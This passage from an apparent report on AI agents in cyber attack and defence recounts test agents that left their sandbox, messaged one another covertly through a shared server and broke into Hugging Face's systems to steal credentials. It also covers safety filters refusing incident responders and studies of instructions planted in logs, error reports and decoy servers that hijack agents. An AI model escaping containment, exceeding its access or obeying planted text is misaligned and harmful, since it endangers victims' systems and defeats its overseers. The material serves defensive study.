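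The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the stricter results as near-parity. They base this on the remaining differences not being statistically significant, but their 95% confidence interval for the gap between break-ins and complete defence runs from defenders ahead by 3.6 percentage points to attackers ahead by 29.7. Both teams in a match also faced the same machine, so the 46 results may contain less information than 46 separate trials would.

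The rates also describe different tasks, so they don't show directly who won. The attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 machines, yet only seven teams achieved a complete defence. Some machines stayed safe because the attacking agent never found the flaw, but an attacker with more than 15 minutes might find it. If an agent patches the hospital group's patient-records server but takes it offline in the process, the wards lose access to their records even if nobody breaks in.

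People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates are probably out of date. The extra burden on the defence may remain even as those rates change, because a defender has to keep services running and an attacker usually doesn't. All 23 matches together cost about $194 in model fees, so an attacker might pay very little for another attempt. Alias Robotics makes the agent software that the study tested, and the paper ends by recommending it to defenders.

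### Steps that agents do not speed up

Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their contest leaves out the slow patching and old systems of real organisations. A defending agent in the contest could change the machine as soon as it found a flaw. Staff at the hospital group must first test a patch, then wait for a maintenance window, an agreed period when they may take the system offline.

Suppose the hospital group takes 43 days to patch the patient-records server: 3 to establish that the flaw affects it, 10 to test the patch and 30 to wait for the next maintenance window. Attackers need 14 days from the patch's release to build a working exploit, so the server is exposed for 29 days. If both sides then use agents, the group's agents make the first step almost instant and halve the testing, which cuts the total to 35 days. The attackers' agents build the exploit in 1 day, so the server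 is exposed for 34 days, five more than before. These figures are invented too, but the same thing will happen wherever waiting takes up most of the defender's time and little of the attacker's.

Agents can shorten the testing by writing tests and running them on a copy of the server. But some faults appear only after days of ordinary use, such as when a weekly job sends billing data to an insurer. An agent also can't move the maintenance window, because the wards need their records and somebody has to agree on when they can go without them. The hospital group could schedule windows more often or buy a second server to take over during repairs, and either would probably reduce the exposure more than a faster agent would.

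Legacy equipment can be even harder to fix. A hospital scanner may run on an operating system whose developer stopped issuing updates years ago. An agent might find a flaw in it within minutes, but there would be no patch to install. The staff could cut the scanner off from most of the network, or replace it at great expense.

### Advantages that remain with defenders

The defender owns the network and can prepare it before an attack. In the first example, the agent's 8-minute response was too slow to stop a 5-minute breakout. If the hospital group stops ward laptops from connecting to one another and requires a second proof of identity for every server, the intruder might need an hour to break out. The agent would then finish with 52 minutes to spare, while an analyst working by hand would still be 10 minutes late. Such measures also work against human intruders and don't depend on how well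 a model interprets an alert.

Preparation also limits the damage when the attacker is faster than the defender. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups and the systems that manage other machines, so that victims can't recover without paying. He recommends storing backups in a form that nobody can alter and keeping them separate from the organisation's main account system. Even an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds then couldn't use a stolen administrator password to destroy them.

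An intruder also has to avoid notice at every step, so each additional step gives the defender another chance to detect the intrusion. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each independently has a 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is about 65%. The hospital group can raise that chance with decoys, such as an account that no employee uses. An agent that tries stolen passwords on every system it can reach, as Claude did for GTG-1002, could easily trigger one.

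Speed may give an attacker away. GTG-1002's agents sent several requests per second at their peak, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Attackers can tell an agent to work slowly enough to pass for a member of staff, but then defenders have more time.

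## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published what they had found in their logs. This is unusual, because intruders don't usually publish their records and accounts of attacks by agents mostly come from one side. Hugging Face released *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report followed in August. Hugging Face had also used AI to notice the intrusion and work out what had happened, so there were agents on both sides.

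### Four and a half days

Hugging Face counts 17,613 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The IT firm noze gives the daily figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
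| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's production systems and gaining administrator access |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

News reports often give a total of 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, nearly 5,000 of which came before the agents entered its production systems on the Saturday. On that day they averaged one action every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), which also quotes Hugging Face's observation that agents replace a failed path faster than earlier attackers could. The agents could therefore fail thousands of times in a few days and still keep going.

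### What the agents reached

OpenAI says its agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts, the internal messaging system and the company's private network. noze reports that one stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters (groups of machines managed together), but OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a foothold in another.

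The agents could also change Hugging Face's source code, and they submitted a draft change to see how its automated build system would respond. Nothing from that draft reached users. Hugging Face checked the software it publishes and found no tampering.

Users suffered little direct harm. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were taking. The agents also read some records of users' searches. OpenAI and Hugging Face both believe the agents were looking for the test's answers. A ransomware group with the same access could have encrypted Hugging Face's systems, so the agents' goal probably limited the damage more than the company's defences did.

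The agents also stored stolen material on public Hugging Face pages, where strangers could find it. A security company's monitoring software automatically copied 510 files from two of these pages, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Some were stolen files that were largely intact. Anyone else watching the pages could have copied the same files, so Hugging Face had to assume that outsiders knew the exposed credentials. The security company's copies also allow a partial check of the two companies' accounts of the intrusion, though they cover only about eight and a half hours of the campaign.

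### Detection over a weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security data, and says it discovered the intrusion when this system connected several signals. That is a success for AI triage, because each signal was weak on its own. SANS, which trains security professionals, says that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation, so an analyst who saw them one at a time might reasonably have dismissed them.

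But the warning didn't bring in a responder quickly enough. noze reports that several security tools produced signals but the alert's severity stayed too low. Tech Trenches gives a slightly different account in *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, saying that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

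A prompt page could have made a large difference. These are the main events of Saturday 11 July, with times in UTC from OpenAI and noze:

- 04:38: the agents obtained the first secrets from a production worker.
- 16:07: they ran their first command on a worker.
- 19:53: they had full control of a machine.
- 22:43: they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over a cluster.

Hugging Face cut the agents' access on Monday, more than two days after the first theft. In the earlier hospital example, detection, decision and containment by hand took 70 minutes. If the same response had begun with the first command, it would have ended at 17:17, more than two and a half hours before the agents controlled a whole machine. People working at an ordinary pace could probably have prevented the worst of the intrusion, though not the theft of secrets that morning. This assumes that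 the first command would have raised an alert, and Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure when the first useful signal appeared.

AI triage is supposed to speed up the decision so that defenders can respond before breakout, but here the result still had to reach somebody who could act on it. It is also unclear how much the language model added, because nobody ran Hugging Face's older detection tools alone against the same intrusion. Those tools might have produced an equally good warning.

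### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face then had to find out which credentials the attacking agents had taken so that it could replace them all. It ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the order of events, listed traces that would help others recognise the attack, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days.

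The agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they stole. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encryption key. If Hugging Face had replaced only that 25%, about three quarters of the recovered secrets would have stayed valid. The company also replaced other credentials as a precaution, which protects against thefts that an investigation misses.

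The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, and its investigators had evidence that most victims never get. Schneier quotes the company explaining that its staff recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from the outside base while stopping the intrusion. The logs were hard to read, and SANS says responders had to work through agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. An analysis model could mistake such material for evidence of damage, so people would still need to check its most important conclusions.

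### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had warnings well before the agents reached Hugging Face. Many of its research agents shared one credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents used it to leave messages for one another on the server, which nobody had intended. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, and also that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been. A month later, agents found a flaw that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator access to the server.

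On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the cyber test and found that agents were exchanging messages through the package server. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity put the package server out of service. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new research tasks. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt server, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says that responders had come across the agents' communication in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood its importance.

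Removing the shared credential was sensible but late, and it wasn't enough because the agents found other weaknesses in the same server. Shared credentials also make investigations harder. If a hundred agents sign in as the same user, staff can't tell from the server's log which one broke the rules, and they can't revoke its access without stopping the other ninety-nine.

OpenAI didn't notice the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and took control of a machine.

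On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already revoked them after the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The two companies then compared other traces and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Technical and human delays

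| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: from the alert of 27 June to taking the server offline | 8 days | Human: staff identified the source and let the test continue |
| OpenAI: from renewed internet access on 8 July to the next alert | 11 days | Technical: monitoring of the models' reasoning had concentrated on coding work and not on tests like this one |
| Hugging Face: from the first theft to cutting access | Under 58 hours | Both: software left the severity too low, and no responder acted in time over the weekend |
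| OpenAI: from the alert of 19 July to stopping the tests | 5.5 hours | Both: staff had to investigate, and the company was still developing tools to halt tests across its systems |
| Both companies: from the disclosure of 16 July to the link | 4 days | Human: each company had half of the evidence |

This division is rough, since people also choose what the software monitors and when it pages someone. Even so, the decision of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and stopping the test then would probably have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face could not have gained that much time by responding faster.

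OpenAI's three alerts all came at weekends, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also took place at a weekend. OpenAI doesn't blame weekend staffing, and three alerts are too few to establish a pattern. But agents work at the same pace all week, so an organisation that responds more slowly at weekends gives them extra time.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

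OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is easier to make after an incident, when investigators know what to look for. Staff received an alert in June and found its source, so a page would have helped only if they had responded to it differently than they did to that alert.

The agents spent a weekend inside a real company without a person directing each step, but most intruders and victims may be in a different position. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it applies to its products, and the model that did most of the work was an unreleased prototype. Criminals may have had nothing as capable in July, although they would have had more reason to hide. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had its own AI hardware and staff who knew how to use it. The hospital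 group would probably have taken longer to notice and understand the intrusion.

### Commercial models' refusals

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face complained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that this choice attracted more attention than the break-in.

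There is a good case for such refusals. A provider sees the text of a request but often can't verify who sent it or why. An explanation of how a malicious program works helps defenders, but it also helps anyone who wants to repair the program and reuse it. Attackers can easily claim to be defenders, as the GTG-1002 operators did with Claude. Willison adds that a model that can turn a flaw into a working attack is much more dangerous than one that only finds flaws, and says that Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse that step.

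Hugging Face, however, wanted to understand an attack that had already happened, not create a new one. A filter that distinguished between these purposes would have been more useful to the investigators, but some risk would remain, because a log may contain working attacks on software that other organisations also use.

Refusals probably do the most good when hosted models are much better than open-weight ones, because refusing then leaves attackers with weaker tools. GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough for analysing logs. An attacker could have used it for that too, so the refusals here delayed the defenders without denying attackers much. That argument wouldn't justify removing safeguards on tasks that open-weight models still do badly. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and it reported the problem to the providers.

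### Access for vetted defenders

A provider can also check the customer instead of judging each request by its text. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two programmes that restrict the most capable cyber models to approved users: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (part of Daybreak) and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Daybreak and Glasswing were still publishing results in early November 2026. The hospital group might qualify for OpenAI's subsidised access.

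Most published results concern finding and repairing flaws, so they show little about how vetted access performs during an intrusion. The hospital group would need approval before an attack, since it would have little time to wait for a provider to check its identity while an intruder was moving between machines. It would also have to confirm that the approved model accepts malicious code. SANS argues that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a fallback model the team has already tested.

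Approved accounts also become worth stealing. The agents in this case collected credentials for almost every kind of service Hugging Face used. An intruder who found the hospital group's approved account might gain access to a model that refuses ordinary customers. Providers would have to monitor how approved customers use their accounts, as well as checking who they are at the start.

Even after vetting, defenders who use an outside company's model may have to send it confidential data. An intrusion log can contain valid passwords, and at a hospital it might contain patient data. In this case, the company could even have been the source of the attack. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had broken in, so if it had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent its evidence to OpenAI without realising that the company was connected to the intrusion.

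### Keeping a self-hosted model ready

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure. The SANS Internet Storm Center, in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, warns organisations not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material. The hospital group could test whether a model refuses to analyse the logs and malicious files from an old incident. The staff already know what happened in that incident, so they could also check whether the model's conclusions are correct.

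Hardware may be a bigger obstacle for the hospital group than for Hugging Face. According to noze, Hugging Face used a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. In the comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller organisations could afford such a model, and another replied that a cluster of four small AI computers would be enough, though nobody there reported testing this. Several hospitals could perhaps share one machine, but they would have to agree on who may use it and how to keep their patients' data apart.

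The hospital group's analysis machine also has to be out of the intruder's reach. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If the analysis machine used the same administrator accounts as the rest of the network, an intruder might control it by the time the staff needed it. It is safer for staff to copy the logs to a separate machine with its own accounts.

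Running a model locally doesn't protect it from text planted in a log. GLM-5.2 had to process thousands of commands and notes that the intruding agents had written, although those agents were mostly trying to finish their test.

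## How easily are both sides' agents hijacked?

An intruder who expects a model to read the logs can write entries aimed at that model. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this works in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They assume the attacker has no password or access to the internal network and can only send requests to public services, such as the hospital group's booking website. The attacker knows that a model will read the logs but not what instructions it has. Delivering the text takes no extra work, because the log records each attack along with whatever the attacker adds to it.

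### Instructions planted in logs

Pandey and Bhujang generated logs of common attacks, including SQL injection and sign-ins with stolen passwords, and had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, analyse them. Under each condition the model read 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. The researchers added a short text to every malicious log, in a field that an outsider controls, such as the attempted username. They tried four kinds of text:

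- A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- Forged authority claims to come from someone senior in the SOC who has already approved the entry.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log and adds a verdict, as if the analysis had finished.
- Disguised text looks like encoded data.

They compared an undefended model with three sets of defences. All three labelled the contents of each field as data. One set added a filter that removed suspicious keywords, and another restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The percentages below are the share of malicious logs on which the planted text succeeded.

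| Task and planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the log: forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify the log: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise the log: forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise the log: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend a response: forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
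| Recommend a response: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all tasks and all four texts | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides never worked in classification, and disguised text never worked at all. The model could still recognise the attacks in those cases, so the successes in the table were probably due to the planted text and not to a model that misses attacks anyway.

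Adding more defences didn't always help. Labels cut the success rate of forged authority in classification from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers to the labels raised it to 33%, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model that believes the claim of authority is more likely to choose "harmless" when it has few answers to choose from. A form with fixed choices, like the one the hospital group's reader fills in, limits what a fooled model can do but may not make the model harder to fool.

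The model did worst on summaries, where it rarely called an attack harmless outright and more often left it out or described it mildly. A security team that only searched the summaries for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of these cases.

The exact percentages are probably out of date. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on artificial logs and gave it no tools. They also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs, but they suppressed none when tested on the real model. Pandey and Bhujang's own figures may become outdated as quickly as those earlier results did.

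### What twenty planted entries achieve

Even the lowest average success rate, 11.8%, gives a persistent attacker good odds. An intruder who sends 20 entries has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.882²⁰) of at least one success if the attempts are independent, which they may not be. The average also includes two kinds of text that almost never worked, and an intruder who has learned that would leave them out and succeed more often.

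One success in 20 doesn't always help the intruder much, however. On average the model would still flag 17 or 18 of the entries, and a single flagged entry can be enough to start an investigation. Even at the 68% rate for forged authority without defences, the probability of hiding all 20 is 0.68²⁰, or about one in 2,000. Planted text is therefore a poor way to hide an attack that leaves many entries if the model judges each one separately, though it may hide an attack that leaves only one or two.

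The odds favour the intruder much more when the agent can act. If a planted sentence could get the hospital group's agent to disable an account or run a command, the intruder would need to succeed with only one of the 20 entries.

### Agents that act on what they read

*LogJack* (2026) planted 42 texts in five kinds of cloud log to test agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems and can run commands to repair them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, ran the planted commands word for word in 86.2% of the trials in which it could act, and some of those commands gave the attacker remote code execution. The study also tested filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source filter. None of those that check a model's input caught the texts once they were formatted as log entries.

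Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, has tried a similar attack on coding agents at real organisations. The attack, which Tenet named Agentjacking, uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from other companies' software. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can copy the key and send a false report. The attacker's report contains a command in a section formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent reads the advice and runs the command with the developer's permissions.

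According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It worked even when the researchers had told the agents to ignore untrusted data. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations whose public keys left them open to such reports. Sentry blocked one planted text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible".

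Accounts differ on how many organisations' agents ran Tenet's code. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says assistants at more than 100 companies did, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says more than 100 agents, not companies, acted on false errors "in controlled testing". Hackread's *Agentjacking* says the tests continued for another week after Tenet published that post, so the count may have grown, or reporters may have confused agents with companies. Tenet also says it confirmed that agents ran the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to single developers. If so, Tenet has evidence from outside the laboratory, which *Friendly Fire* didn't have.

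Coding agents are not defensive agents, but Tenet presented a version aimed at security staff on 9 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how it works with a firewall from Cloudflare:

1. The attacker sends a malicious request that contains planted text.
2. The firewall correctly blocks the request and records it word for word.
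3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent takes the planted text for a genuine finding and changes the organisation's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find its website and email.
5. The agent reports that it has solved the problem, while the attacker receives the organisation's traffic.

Tenet reports that this succeeded in nine out of ten runs against Claude Code. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. In the same month, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Both results may be correct. Tenet may have used a different model or approval mode, which Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report, and Tenet designed its text for one particular task.

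Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable is harder to accept. It seems to rest on how many of these companies use the affected products: 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service. But a company is exposed only if it has also connected an agent that can read the logs and act on them.

### Testing tools hijacked by the servers they test

An agent that tests systems for flaws reads whatever those systems send back. If the hospital group points one at a server that an intruder already controls, the intruder writes the replies. In *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tried this on CAI, a testing agent from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works.

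In their main example, the agent first asks the server for basic information and gets an ordinary reply. It then fetches a web page containing a note that looks like a system message. According to the note, the page has a flaw, and anyone assigned to exploit it should run an encoded command. The agent decodes the command, takes it for evidence of a flaw and prepares to run it. The researchers stopped the agent at that point, before the command could give the attacker control of the tester's machine.

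Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. The planted text worked because it suited the agent's task, as in *Friendly Fire*. Strange commands are normal input for an agent told to find and exploit flaws. CAI also marked the server's replies as data, but the two researchers think the marks led the model to treat the contents as trustworthy. They didn't test this explanation separately.

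After Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning added several layers of checks, none of 140 attempts succeeded. The checks searched for phrases and encodings that these attacks used, so the result shows that the checks block known attacks. The two researchers call the protection fragile and expect new models to open ways around it.

### Why filters fail when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of defences against changing attacks, by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had blocked nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. Against each defence, an automated attacker repeatedly proposed several texts, measured how close each came to succeeding, and revised the best. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to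 get past the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Over 95%, up from as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95%, up from as little as 1% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96%, up from 2% |
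| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector checks the text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector checks the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Detectors fail partly because they are models too. Developers train them on past attacks, and an attacker can keep changing a text until it no longer resembles those attacks. Many of the successful texts also contained nothing obviously malicious. In one, a supposed company rule required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector that flagged such sentences would also flag many genuine company rules.

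SOC logs are full of attacks, so a filter that removed everything suspicious would also remove the evidence the agent needs.

The automated attacker behind these figures saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also gave it plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An intruder at the hospital group wouldn't see any scores and might raise an alert with each failed attempt. But if the group used a commercial detector, the intruder could get a copy and practise on it first. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because these stop careless attackers.

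Later studies also found that adaptive attacks get past defences more often than fixed ones, though the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on a small open-weight model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. On another small model, the average success rate rose by 11.5 percentage points.

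*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an adaptive attacker could get a model to reveal secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. GPT-5.4, with its default safety settings, revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them all after a longer attack. Only a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

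That result supports putting fixed rules around a model, but only for outputs that a rule can recognise, which include a known password but not a wrong verdict of "harmless".

### How well the newest models resist

By autumn 2026 the best models resisted nearly all the attacks in public tests. In one contest where people write the attacks, they succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, tested whether a stronger attacker would still succeed.

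They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user while an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure reading. The attacker was a group of 16 agents working in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 texts, and the agents shared notes and could see which texts had come closest to succeeding. An attack counted as a success only if the targeted agent called the right tool with practically the right values.

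| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

The attacking agents in all of these tests ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker models attacked it, Argon resisted almost every attack for 150 tries. A defensive agent's safety therefore depends on which models its attackers can use, and a model that resists every attack this year may not once attackers have better models.

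The test probably overstates the danger in some respects. The attacker's goals were harmless, so the agents had no reason to refuse them on safety grounds. The researchers had also turned off the filters Google normally runs around Gemini. In a smaller test with Google's protections on, agents running on GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, with 25 tries at each. And few intruders could make 300 tries against a hospital without anyone noticing, though they could practise elsewhere.

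The models differ enough to affect what a defender should buy. The difference also complicates Hugging Face's advice to keep a self-hosted model ready for emergencies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, and the newer GLM-5.3 was hijacked in 99 of the 100 scenarios here. A model that doesn't refuse to read malicious code may also follow instructions hidden in it. The hospital group could still use such a model to reconstruct an attack if it gave the model no tools and checked the important conclusions against the logs.

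### Decoys and planted text for attackers' agents

Attackers' agents have to read untrusted text as well. An intruding agent learns about a network from server replies, file names and settings, and the defender can write all of these. Defenders have used decoys against human intruders for decades. A honeypot is a fake system that no employee needs, so any visit to it is suspicious. A canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alert when somebody tries it.

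In late 2024, researchers began adding instructions to the decoys. Dario Pasquini and two colleagues built Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). It runs fake services whose replies contain planted instructions. These can divert the attacking agent or, in an active mode, lead it to compromise the attacker's own machine. At about the same time, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, put a honeypot on the open internet to see whether AI agents were already attacking real systems. It contained instructions that would make an agent reveal itself and measured how quickly visitors responded, which can help tell a program from a person.

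*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented at a security conference in 2025, proposes defences that hide real systems and plant bait and traps. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), these defences make an attacker's agent follow false leads, use up its budget and report wrong findings to its operator. A false report can help the defender more than blocking the attack, because an attacker who believes the intrusion succeeded may not try again.

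Planted instructions may be losing their effect on attackers' agents for the same reason that fixed attacks are losing theirs on defenders' agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Some newer decoys therefore rely on false information and give no instructions. In *AgentTrap* (2026), for example, the decoy gives the agent a series of fake responses that build on one another, each seeming to confirm the last. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help here, because the model is drawing a reasonable conclusion from false evidence.

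### Laboratory results from 2026

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes decoys that lure an attacking agent away from a vulnerable web application and into an isolated system, where its attack can appear to succeed. The researchers developed the decoys using Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker on 40 tasks involving critical flaws. They then ran a different attacking agent, ARTEX, on the same tasks and on 20 flaws not used in the design. With decoys in place, ARTEX compromised no real targets, and all its successful attacks hit the isolated system. The results on the 20 new flaws are better evidence because the researchers couldn't have tailored the decoys to them, but 20 is too few to rule out occasional failures.

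In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked what decoys add once a defender has fixed the real weakness. He built a small server with confidential records and a page that leaked a working key to them. In a first trial, an agent running on a small model ignored every decoy, took the real key and copied the records within six requests. The decoys were not on its route to the records, so it had no reason to look at them.

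Ghifiardi then tested an even smaller model in 60 sessions under three conditions:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the server cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page is gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The page offers a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented the thefts, with or without a decoy. The canary key also let the server detect and block the agent in the 19 sessions where the agent used the key. If the leak had only been closed, the agent could have looked for another way in.

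Decoys can also trigger a block very quickly. In a separate test on Google's cloud, with a scripted attacker in place of a model, the first blocked request came within about 0.3 seconds of a sign-in to a honeypot. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike reported took 27 seconds. The block was fast because no model had to interpret the alert, which also meant there was no triage agent to hijack. All 100 requests that another client made afterwards went through.

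These tests used small models on one artificial server, and more capable attackers may behave differently. Some agents can recognise honeypots, and *Say Shibboleth* mentions attackers who let their agents skip any machine that looks like one. Defenders might be able to protect real machines by making them look like honeypots. But recognising a trap doesn't always help the attacker. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in *Friendly Fire*.

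Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key but used the canary key it found instead, and lost its access. Security teams trust decoys because employees have no reason to touch them, but that assumption is weaker when employees use agents that try whatever they find. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block he used.

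### Whether the weakness is equal on both sides

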